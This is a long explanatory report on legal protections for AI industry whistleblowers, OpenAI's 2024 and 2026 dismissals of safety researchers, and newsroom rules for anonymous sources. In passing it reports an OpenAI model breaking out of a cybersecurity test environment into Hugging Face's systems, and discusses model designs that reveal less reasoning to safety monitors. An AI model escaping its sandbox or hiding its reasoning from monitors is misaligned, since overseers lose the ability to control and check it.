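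The same law can protect a worker who goes to the press, mainly as a last resort or in an emergency. An authority that has already received the worker's report generally has three months to respond, or six in justified cases. A disclosure that meets the directive's conditions is lawful even if it contains trade secrets. These rights exist in the national law of each member state, so they are most useful to someone employed in Dublin or Paris. An engineer in San Francisco could write to the AI Office, but would struggle to use the directive against a Californian employer.

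Britain has left the EU, so Google DeepMind's London staff rely on a 1998 British statute. It covers dangers to health or safety even when no law has been broken. It also protects disclosures to the press, but under strict conditions. The worker must reasonably believe the information is substantially true and must not be acting for personal gain. The worker must generally have told the employer or a regulator already, or have good reason to fear doing so. Going to the press must be reasonable in the circumstances. These conditions limit how far the statute can override the lifetime ban on criticism.

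### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would create a federal law specifically to protect private-sector AI workers. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, introduced the bill on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would bar employers from firing, demoting, threatening, blacklisting or otherwise punishing a worker for reporting an "AI violation" or a security lapse that could allow the theft of advanced AI technology. The bill defines an AI violation as a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

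Under the bill, the danger an employee reports does not have to be illegal. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned a government body, but the bill very likely would have.

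The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law that protects federal government employees. Teresa Chambers, a police chief, had told The Washington Post that too few officers were patrolling a parkway. In her 2010 case, a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might come and how serious it would be. On that approach, "this model helped testers shut down a hospital network, and we release it on Tuesday" is a strong report, while "some future model could kill us all" is weaker, even if the employee sincerely believes it.

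Luskin writes in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that workers would not have to prove that anyone broke the law, only that they acted in good faith. The bill's wording is a little stricter, since a worker who turns out to be wrong must have "reasonably" believed there was a violation. Courts usually take that to mean that someone with similar training who knew similar facts could have believed it too.

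Grassley's bill lists who may receive a report: regulators, law enforcement, members and committees of Congress, the worker's supervisor, and others at the employer with power to investigate or act. Reporters are not on the list, so the bill would not protect an AI engineer who went to the press. Federal employees already have more freedom to do so. In 2003 Robert MacLean, a US air marshal, told a reporter that his agency was cancelling marshals on overnight flights despite a hijacking threat. The agency fired him, but in 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that his disclosure was eligible for protection.

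#### Contractors and waivers

The original U.S. Senate text of the bill already covers current and former independent contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues credit a later version with adding them. The bill protects suppliers' employees less well. A data worker employed by a supplier to rate a model's answers could safely report a danger to a supervisor there or to a regulator. But telling the AI company that built the model would not clearly be protected, because the bill covers internal reports only if they go to someone at the worker's own employer.

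No contract could waive the bill's rights, and a company could not make a worker go through private arbitration before seeking relief. A worker could therefore ignore a confidentiality agreement when writing to a senator about a covered danger. The bill does not ban confidentiality or non-disparagement clauses, though, and they would still apply to everything said in public. It also does not clearly prevent a company from making vested equity conditional on signing one. Cancelling a former employee's equity because they went to a regulator would probably be illegal retaliation, but the bill is not aimed at companies that cancel it because the employee refused to sign.

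#### Proving retaliation

Under the bill, a worker would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could sue in federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. A successful worker would get the job back, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal fees. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) cites a six-year time limit, but that limit applies to the lawsuit. The initial complaint would be due within 90 days, because the bill borrows its complaint procedures from an aviation safety statute. A worker who relied on the six-year limit might therefore miss the earlier deadline and lose the chance to bring a case.

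The aviation statute also sets the burden of proof. The worker has to show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The employer then has to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired the worker even without the report. This rule could decide a case like one that Sayidali and colleagues recount. OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her objections had nothing to do with the firing. She denies discriminating. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but a rule that makes the company prove its reason would at least bring out the evidence.

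### The attempt to pass it in September 2026

The Senate referred Grassley's bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on the day he introduced it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reported that 22 groups had written to that committee's chair, Bill Cassidy, in support of the bill. In June 2026, more than a year after the bill was introduced, the unofficial tracker LegisLetter's *S. 1792* still listed the referral as the latest action.

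Grassley then tried twice to bypass the committee. In June 2026, he and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. In late September, according to Legal 500, he tried to fast-track the original bill by unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote if no senator objects.

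The attempt did not make the bill law, and on 5 November Legal 500 described the bill as still pending. Legal 500 names no objector and does not describe how the attempt ended, so it is unclear who or what stopped it.

*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. Grassley's request probably concerned a different bill, and its failure is less well documented. On 16 September Rand Paul objected to John Kennedy's bill requiring a "kill switch" in advanced AI systems (Anews, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) reports a Republican objection to a bill by Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia. Grassley's request may never have reached the Senate floor. Party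 leaders usually ask senators' offices privately whether anyone objects to a fast-track request, and an objection at that stage can block the request without any public exchange.

As of early December 2026, the Act is still a bill, with no sign of movement since Legal 500's report. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will expire and Grassley would have to reintroduce it. The defence bill offers another chance. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, by Lau, Frame and colleagues, describes a continuing push to add chip export controls to that bill, but it is unclear whether the whistleblower amendment is still under consideration. The next Senate's Democratic majority may help, though the Act has three Republican sponsors, so it is not obvious that party divisions were holding it up.

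Other federal proposals overlap with Grassley's:

- The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft of June 2026 that its sponsors later split into separate bills, had its own whistleblower protections. It could also take some away. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports from a sponsor's office that it would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. It is uncertain whether SB 53's whistleblower section would survive this.
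- A House bill introduced on 9 October would protect people who report wrongdoing at companies under the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026) announced it as a film about Frances Haugen, the Facebook whistleblower, reached cinemas.

Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that separate talks on AI safety were at a standstill in late September and that no committee could act before the November election.

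### One engineer, three conversations

Suppose Ana, an engineer at a frontier AI company, builds the feature that lets a chatbot remember past conversations. While testing it, she finds that a model due for release next week will guide a beginner through shutting down a hospital's computers. She expects attacks on individual hospitals, each of which might kill a few patients. The company knows about the problem, has followed its published safety plan, and considers the risk acceptable. As far as Ana can tell, it has broken no law. She tells her manager, then a regulator, and then a newspaper.

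| Law | Manager | Regulator | Newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| US securities law | No | No | No |
| California's SB 53 | No | No | No |
| New York's labour law | Yes | Yes, after giving the company a chance to act | No |
| EU directive with the AI Act | If she suspects a breach | If she suspects a breach | If she suspects a breach, as a last resort or in an emergency |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not in force) | Probably | Yes | No |

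If Ana works in San Francisco, her protection is in doubt even when she talks to her manager. SB 53 does not cover her because her job does not include managing safety risks. Moving to the safety team would not help, because a few deaths at each hospital fall far short of the law's threshold of 50 in one incident. Even an attack on 60 hospitals at once might not qualify, because a person would be using the model to attack, and SB 53's wording on cyberattacks concerns a model acting without meaningful human oversight. The company might welcome her warning or have a policy against retaliation, but SB 53 would not require either.

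If Ana worked in the company's New York office, she could safely tell her manager, and could go to a public body after giving the company a reasonable chance to act. With release a week away, she could argue that the danger was imminent and she did not have to wait. If she worked in Dublin, she would need to connect her concern to the AI Act, perhaps by reporting that the company had not adequately reduced a systemic risk.

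Grassley's bill would clearly protect her letter to a regulator, because the company had decided to release a model it knew was dangerous. Protection for her first conversation with her manager is slightly less certain. The bill covers a *failure* to respond to a danger, and arguably there is no failure until someone has had time to respond. A court would probably not read the bill so literally, since that would punish workers for raising problems early, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding a few words.

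When Ana calls the newspaper, every American law in the table no longer protects her. Labour law might help if she and her colleagues were protesting about their own working conditions, but they are not. Her confidentiality agreement applies in full, and the company can fire and sue her. In Dublin she could reasonably argue that the danger was imminent. In San Francisco her best protection may be that the reporter keeps her name out of the article, which makes her less likely to be caught but gives her no legal right if she is.

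### Objections to wider protection

The companies' objection about trade secrets is weak against confidential reports to officials. Trade-secret law already allows those reports when a worker suspects a violation, and Grassley's bill would add only reports of dangers that break no law. The objection is stronger against the bill's list of recipients, which includes every member of Congress. A report on how someone could steal a model would be useful to a thief, and most congressional offices are not equipped to store such a report safely. Congress could address this risk by naming a secure channel for technical material, without narrowing what workers may report.

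A company might also object that "substantial and specific danger" is too vague for AI. Staff at these companies often disagree about risk, and a release that one researcher considers reckless may look cautious to another. If every overruled researcher could claim protection, managers might avoid hiring people who worry, or stop showing them test results. Sayidali and colleagues reply that federal law has used the standard for decades. That suggests courts can apply it, but the older cases mostly concern dangers that judges can picture, such as an unguarded flight or an understaffed road. Judges have much less experience assessing the risk that a model will misbehave after release.

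California avoided vagueness by setting numerical thresholds, but these are hard to apply. An engineer rarely knows whether a flaw will hurt 40 people or 60, and should not have to spend a week working it out before telling anyone. The "reasonable cause to believe" standard helps, but a cautious employee will read the threshold and conclude that the law does not cover them.

Some employers worry that a worker who expects to be fired for poor work will file a safety complaint to become harder to dismiss. This happens under other whistleblower laws, and the aviation statute's burden of proof favours the worker once there is some evidence linking the complaint to the firing. An employer with good records of poor performance can still win. The employers mostly at risk are those that keep bad records, or that decide to fire someone soon after a complaint and only then look for a reason.

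Protecting disclosures to the press is the most contested step, and Grassley's bill does not include it. A regulator can keep the details of a dangerous capability confidential, but readers of a newspaper article might learn how to use it. A mistaken claim can also damage a company more in public than in a letter to an official. The argument for protection is that a regulator may have no power to act on a lawful danger, so in the United States Ana could report properly and still see the release go ahead. The EU's compromise requires her to go to an authority first and wait up to three months, or six, unless the danger is imminent. If the model were due out in a week, her protection would depend almost entirely on how a court read that exception, and she would not find out until after she had spoken.

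## Testimony given under the speaker's own name

In May 2024 Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, described his exit agreement on X, a day after OpenAI released him from it. He had signed it only to keep his vested equity. He had left about a year earlier on good terms, with no plans to criticise the company, so he assumed that nearly everyone who left had received the same agreement.

Hilton also gave readers a reason to be careful with accounts like his own. OpenAI could still decide which former employees could sell their shares, and he expected this to keep many of them quiet. He thought OpenAI was sincere about treating everyone equally, but he asked for a legally enforceable promise, one it could not later take back, that all former staff could sell on equal terms. Until OpenAI made that promise, he wrote, the public should not expect former employees to be candid.

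Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, resigned from OpenAI that same month and called for better decision-making, accountability and transparency there. Krueger said the courage of Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign the exit agreement, had made it easier to speak, and that many people across the industry were less able to. All three continued to criticise OpenAI publicly. Fortune lists them among the signatories of a later open letter about the company's plan to escape its nonprofit's control, and they joined a court brief accusing it of betraying its original mission.

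### Approval to publish

Kokotajlo also described a limit on current employees. He told Fortune's Sharon Goldman in August 2024 that there was a chilling effect on OpenAI staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and that the company's communications and lobbying teams had gained influence over what was considered appropriate to publish. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, but did not address his point about publishing. His claim is hard to check because outsiders don't see the papers a company decides not to release.

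Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on preparing for AGI, left two months later. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* notes that he gave publishing constraints as one of his reasons. In his own essay about leaving, Brundage, who had helped write OpenAI's policies, called some constraints reasonable. But he said so many people now reviewed the company's publications, from so many angles, that he could not publish on everything he considered important. His complaint is more convincing because he accepts the purpose of the rules. OpenAI said it supported his decision to continue his policy research outside the industry.

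Neither man described an outright ban. But a review that drags on until the author gives up can have much the same effect, and there is no refusal that anyone could leak.

### Aschenbrenner's dismissal

In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. *Articles about recent OpenAI departures*, a forum post, lists both among the people who had recently left, but only Aschenbrenner has told his side in any detail. He did so in June 2024 in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. His version runs roughly as follows:

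1. He wrote a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets. After a serious security incident, he sent the memo to some members of the board.
2. OpenAI's human resources department gave him a formal warning for doing so.
3. He sent three outside researchers a brainstorming document about preparing for AGI, after removing what he considered sensitive. He said this was normal practice at the time.
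4. OpenAI later treated that document as a leak. When he asked which part was confidential, the company pointed to a passage about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028.
5. OpenAI fired him, and told him that it would only have given him a warning if not for the security memo.

He had also refused to sign the November 2023 staff letter demanding that the board resign. *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn*, a blog post summarising the interview, cautions that this is only Aschenbrenner's side and notes that OpenAI had not responded after more than a week. In July a spokesperson told The New York Times that Aschenbrenner's security concerns had not led to his departure, and that the company disagreed with his description of its security.

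Both sides therefore accept that he raised the concerns, but they disagree about whether he lost his job for raising them. The written warning and the record of his final meeting could settle much of the dispute, but neither is public.

### The resignations of 2026

Several people announced within a few days of each other in February 2026 that they were leaving OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. They said very little about how free they were to speak.

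Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, criticised advertising in ChatGPT in a New York Times essay explaining her resignation. Publishing it would have put the vested equity of anyone bound by the 2024 exit agreement at risk, so the essay is still mildly informative. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote in his farewell letter that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, including at the company. He wanted to study poetry and practise "courageous speech", but he did not accuse Anthropic of silencing him. The xAI co-founders Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba left with warm public thanks, and Musk said the company had reorganised and parted ways with some people. A founder with a large shareholding has reason to be gracious whatever he thinks, so it's hard to read much into the goodbyes.

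The resignation that drew by far the most attention was that of Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, on 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from vast amounts of text. He announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, saying that both companies were gambling with people's lives. The post had more than 115 million views by the following evening, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*.

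According to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*, Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press to sound sensible, but that he had heard the same people express fear in private. No contract requires them to soften their language. If he is right, the public would underestimate how worried these people are even if every company ended its confidentiality agreements.

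Both admirers and critics called Coxon a whistleblower. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that he rejects the label, because he revealed no company secrets and was only saying in public what AI researchers discuss among themselves. He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he worried that pressure to race would lead it to do so later.

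Anthropic's senior staff largely agreed with Coxon. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger's reply is better evidence than Coxon's resignation of whether Anthropic's staff can voice alarming opinions, because Hubinger still worked there and could have lost his job.

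### How OpenAI came to fire three safety researchers

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI. One of their main concerns was chain-of-thought, the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer. Researchers can read it to catch a model planning something harmful, an ability they call monitorability. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper, co-authored by Wang, that urged companies to preserve monitorability.

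The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account of the events before the dismissals. In the summer of 2026, workers at several AI companies were discussing new model designs that could reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal OpenAI channel. By August, he and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. Balesni says OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

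Korbak also dealt with Greenblatt through an investigation of OpenAI. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI agreed to let METR, the outside evaluator, investigate, and Korbak became OpenAI's main technical contact. METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help analyse the logs, and Korbak communicated with him over OpenAI's Slack and over Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak argued internally that METR would not get enough access.

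METR published its report in late August. On 1 September The Information reported that Astra, OpenAI's newest model, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused". Within weeks OpenAI told employees it was investigating the leak.

Security staff then called in several employees, including the three researchers, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the security staff suspected Greenblatt of being the leaker and wanted to read the researchers' Signal messages to him. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set those messages to disappear. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous 2 p.m. meetings and fired them. Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired, denies giving confidential information to The Information.

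OpenAI probably fired the researchers between 28 September and 1 October. The exact date is not public, but the researchers said on 8 October that they had lost their jobs the week before, and Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) covered the news on 1 October.

### What OpenAI told each of them

None of the three says that OpenAI gave a written explanation, so the public has only their recollections of what managers said aloud.

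Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him because of how he had communicated with METR. He said he was given no other reason and no details of what he had said or when. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces the thread, in which he added, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." He later told The Wall Street Journal that the stated problem was his use of "unsanctioned channels" with a third party. He and Balesni both said OpenAI's leaders had cited the disappearing messages. Korbak's later account is more specific than his first, but the two are compatible, since Greenblatt was working for METR and some of the conversation took place on Signal.

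OpenAI told Balesni that he was talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies.

OpenAI gave Wang a different reason, that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, and it had not. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake, reported it immediately and told nobody what it contained. An OpenAI spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the company did not object to the access itself, but it is not clear what it did object to.

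The spokeswoman also said that OpenAI had not approved Signal for such conversations, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak answered that disappearing messages are a basic security precaution across Silicon Valley. Both could be right, because the setting keeps messages from anyone who steals the phone and also from an employer's investigators. If the deleted messages were harmless, Korbak and Balesni have lost the best evidence of that.

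### The letter and OpenAI's answer

Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to three bodies responsible for safety at OpenAI: its Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. They sent the letter privately, then made it public on 8 October. They denied being the source for The Information's article and said they had followed the working norms of the time. Engadget reports that they also said they had coordinated their outside conversations with board members and top executives.

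Most of the letter is about the colleagues they left behind. Until the previous week, they wrote, staff could disagree openly and OpenAI encouraged them to consult independent safety organisations. Now former colleagues were afraid to do either. The letter made three recommendations:

- OpenAI must keep its public commitment to embed outside safety auditors in the company, and must not use the dismissals as a pretext to withdraw from it.
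- It must preserve the monitorability of frontier models.
- It must continue to support open dialogue between its safety researchers and those elsewhere.

The researchers also asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups and to circulate the letter among staff.

The day before the letter became public, an OpenAI research leader told staff in a memo that the company "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations. The blogger thezvi, who writes about AI, pointed out that OpenAI would have expressed support whether or not it meant it.

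OpenAI responded publicly on 9 October. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* carries the full statement, in which the company's research leaders said a thorough investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. They said the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns or speaking out, that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and that it was "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. They also said the investigation had uncovered a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described, but they did not say what the breach was.

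The researchers believe OpenAI had another motive. Korbak thought the company had fired him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor its models. Balesni wrote that the company had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests, according to the Associated Press (2026).

### Reasons to doubt each side

Korbak had earlier posted that he was happy to be allowed to criticise OpenAI, which counts somewhat against his theory. The company also employed 394 people who had signed a petition to slow down AI development, so signing it can hardly have been enough to get Wang fired. And OpenAI had a real leak to investigate.

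However, a company can tolerate critics in general and still get rid of the most effective ones. Beyond expressing opinions, Korbak was pressing for METR to see more, and Balesni was seeking an industry-wide commitment that would have ruled out certain model designs. The leak also concerned the subject they had been raising internally, so investigators would have reached them early whether they were acting honestly or looking for an excuse to get rid of them.

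The most useful missing evidence is how OpenAI treated other employees. Investigators questioned more people than these three. OpenAI's stated reason would look like a pretext if some of the others had also used disappearing messages with outsiders and kept their jobs, and it would be easier to believe if nobody else had done anything similar.

The dispute also resembles Aschenbrenner's. Both he and Balesni say they removed sensitive material from a document about safety and then showed it to an outside researcher. In each case the employee decided what was sensitive, and OpenAI later objected. To avoid the same outcome, an employee would need the company to check the document first and approve it in writing.

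### What remains undisclosed

OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, whether any of it reached someone who should not have had it, or which policy each person broke. It is also unclear who gave The Information its story.

At a New York City Council hearing on 5 October, council members questioned Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations. Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* reports that Dwyer said she had not been involved in the decision and did not know whether it concerned sharing information. She said she did know that OpenAI had strong policies against retaliation.

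Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October with 11 sets of questions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that they asked what the three fired employees had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They set a deadline of 13 November, and no reply is publicly known.

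The same lawmakers raised an earlier case, reported by The New York Times. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees had warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. Nobody appears to have punished the two for speaking up, which is consistent with OpenAI's claim that it welcomes internal debate. But an employee whose internal warning has no effect has more reason to raise it outside the company, where OpenAI's rules are much stricter.

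Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concluded that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. This is slightly overstated, because the public also learned a good deal from METR, though METR saw only what OpenAI let it see. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argued that OpenAI's dismissals show the risks of letting companies regulate themselves. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and so is not neutral, but the argument holds even if OpenAI had good reasons, because nobody outside the company can check them.

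### November and December 2026

OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The researchers had feared that the company would use their dismissal to pull back from METR, but so far it has not. Altman had promised in September that access would be comparable to an employee's, and the terms fell short of that.

Some of the terms restrict what staff may tell the assessors. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story carried by HeadTopics, Sydney Von Arx, founder of an AI safety research group, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo works from a list of approved employees. If any other employee approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's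 internal Slack.

According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo also may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that the team skipped a test, and OpenAI declines to confirm this, Apollo cannot include the claim in its report without other proof. Apollo can, however, say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions, so readers would know that something was missing.

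All three researchers criticised the arrangement as a retreat from Altman's promise and said it would make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wanted. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

In their letter, the researchers asked for clear rules on working with outsiders. The approved list is quite clear, but it does not give them the openness they wanted. An engineer who is not on the list now knows that OpenAI will hear about any contact with Apollo before the conversation gets far, and someone with a complaint about their manager would probably not contact Apollo at all.

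The state of California also sued OpenAI in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta accused the company of having a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. The case is not about the dismissals, but it could force OpenAI to hand over documents and its employees to testify under oath, so it may reveal more about how the company treats internal warnings than the public exchange has. As of early December, neither side is known to have published new evidence about why the three lost their jobs.

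### How much a name is worth

Readers can look up what a named speaker worked on and judge whether that person was in a position to know. Coxon worked on pretraining and had been at Anthropic for only four months, so he was well placed to hear how colleagues talked but less so to judge how carefully the company tested its models. Wang can describe what she did with an executive's email but can only guess why OpenAI's leaders decided to fire her. In general, named speakers are most reliable about what they signed, what they did and what managers told them, and least reliable about the company's motives.

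Other people can also confirm or contradict a named speaker. Sofia Liguori's account of her Google DeepMind contract led former colleagues to find similar clauses in their own contracts. They would have found it harder to act on a vague report from an unnamed person.

Readers can also ask whether a named speaker stood to gain financially. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his equity there would have vested, so he gained nothing from the company's success. He still owned equity in OpenAI, and his warning might have reduced its value. That makes a selfish motive less likely, but some critics see his resignation as part of a coordinated plot to bring in regulation that favours the biggest companies. Coxon says he decided to leave on his own and only then sought advice from friends and people in AI safety, who quickly amplified what he said.

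Korbak, Balesni and Wang probably have a grievance, as people who lose their jobs often do, but that doesn't make their facts wrong. OpenAI does not dispute that Korbak dealt with METR as part of his job, and its objection to Signal implies that the chats took place. Readers can rely on points like these, on which both sides agree. The three also say they never gave confidential information to outsiders, and OpenAI alleges a further breach of trust, but each of these claims rests only on the word of the side making it.

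OpenAI said that it generally keeps employment matters private, but in the same statement it accused three named people of a serious breach that it would not describe. The three cannot rebut an accusation without knowing what it is. Employers have some good reasons for saying little, such as the risk of a lawsuit, and the details here might also reveal how OpenAI designs its models. But if the three gave OpenAI written permission to publish its findings about them, with the trade secrets removed, privacy would no longer be a reason to withhold the details.

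It is harder to judge how much the dismissals have frightened the remaining staff. Korbak said that colleagues had told him they were afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns. He did not say how many, and frightened staff may be more likely than others to contact a fired colleague. Pamela Mishkin and Girish Sastry publicly criticised OpenAI over the firings, but as former employees they could not lose their jobs there for doing so. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that AI companies fear their staff will come to see them as the bad guys, because that would make it harder to keep and hire talented people. That might explain why OpenAI answered the letter within days. OpenAI's current staff were best able to say whether the answer convinced anyone, but thezvi noted at the time that none of them had commented on the dismissals.

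## How journalists handle anonymous sources at AI companies

Employees who will not criticise their company under their own names sometimes talk to reporters anonymously. Readers then cannot check what the source worked on or who gains from the story, so they rely on a reporter and an editor to have checked. The Associated Press (2024) lets its journalists use anonymous material only if it is vital to the story, they cannot get it any other way, and the source is reliable and in a position to have direct knowledge. Reuters and The New York Times have similar rules.

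### From a tip to a printed sentence

Suppose Ruth, an economist at an AI company, tells a reporter that her managers blocked her paper on job losses because it would embarrass the company.

The reporter has to establish that Ruth is who she says she is. Reuters' *Standards & Values* tells journalists to consider carefully whether the person they are communicating with is an imposter. *The Essentials of Reuters sourcing*, an older guide archived in 2011, recommended calling back through the organisation's switchboard. That works for an official spokesperson, but calling to ask whether Ruth works there could reveal to the company that she has been talking to the press. The reporter would do better to ask Ruth for proof of employment.

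At least one editor must also know her name before publication. The New York Times called this a "hard-and-fast rule" in a 2016 memo that Poynter (2016) published in full. The Associated Press requires a manager to know the name and keep it confidential. At Reuters, the source's agreement is with the agency rather than the reporter, so a supervisor with a legitimate editorial reason can ask who the source is. Ruth may think she is confiding in one person when two or three will know her name. For this reason, the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *Best Practices* advises reporters not to promise that they will never share a source's name.

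Next, the reporter asks how Ruth knows. A 2010 New York Times memo, reproduced in Gawker's *New York Times Warns Newsroom on Anonymous Sources*, suggested questions such as whether the source was at the meeting or had seen the document. Ruth wrote the paper, and her manager told her on a call that it would not go out, so she knows about the refusal firsthand. But unless a manager also told her that the paper would embarrass the company, she is inferring that reason, and the reporter needs separate evidence for it.

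Documents help because they don't depend on the source's memory. An email from a manager would show what he wrote and when, though it might be one message from a long argument. If a story depends on documents, the Associated Press requires the reporter to describe, as far as possible, how they were obtained.

Ruth and the reporter also have to agree on how the article will describe her. The Associated Press forbids describing someone only as "a source". The older Reuters guide also rejected "informed sources", because the agency should never quote an uninformed one. In an example about a company nearing bankruptcy, the Ethics and Journalism Initiative prefers "a person who read the board meeting minutes and saw the filing" to "an anonymous source", because readers can then see how the person knows. Ruth might accept "a person who worked on the paper".

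The reporter also considers Ruth's motive. She may want the public to see her findings, or she may be angry about a promotion. Neither makes her account false, but a possible grudge gives the reporter a reason to look for an innocent explanation, such as a reviewer who found a mistake in her data. Reuters tells its journalists to try to disprove their stories as well as prove them.

Journalists give the company a chance to respond. The Associated Press requires "a real effort" to get a response from anyone it portrays negatively. It also forbids writing that someone declined to comment when the article already quotes that person anonymously. Otherwise, an executive could brief a reporter in private and be described in the same article as having refused to talk.

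Finally, the article should explain why it withholds her name. The Associated Press always requires a reason, but the 2010 New York Times memo let writers leave it out if it was obvious or they had nothing useful to add, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. The memo also warned that describing a source as "not authorized" to speak tells readers little. This is especially true at AI companies, where hardly anyone is authorized to discuss unpublished work with a reporter. A reason such as "because the company recently dismissed colleagues over contact with outsiders" would tell readers much more.

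A story like Ruth's would need high-level approval at The New York Times. Under the 2016 memo, if the main news in a story comes entirely from anonymous sources, a department head must discuss the sourcing with one of the paper's top editors. The Times accepted that this would slow reporters down and that the paper would occasionally lose a scoop. It had recently walked back a report, based on anonymous sources, that the Justice Department was opening a criminal investigation into Hillary Clinton's emails.

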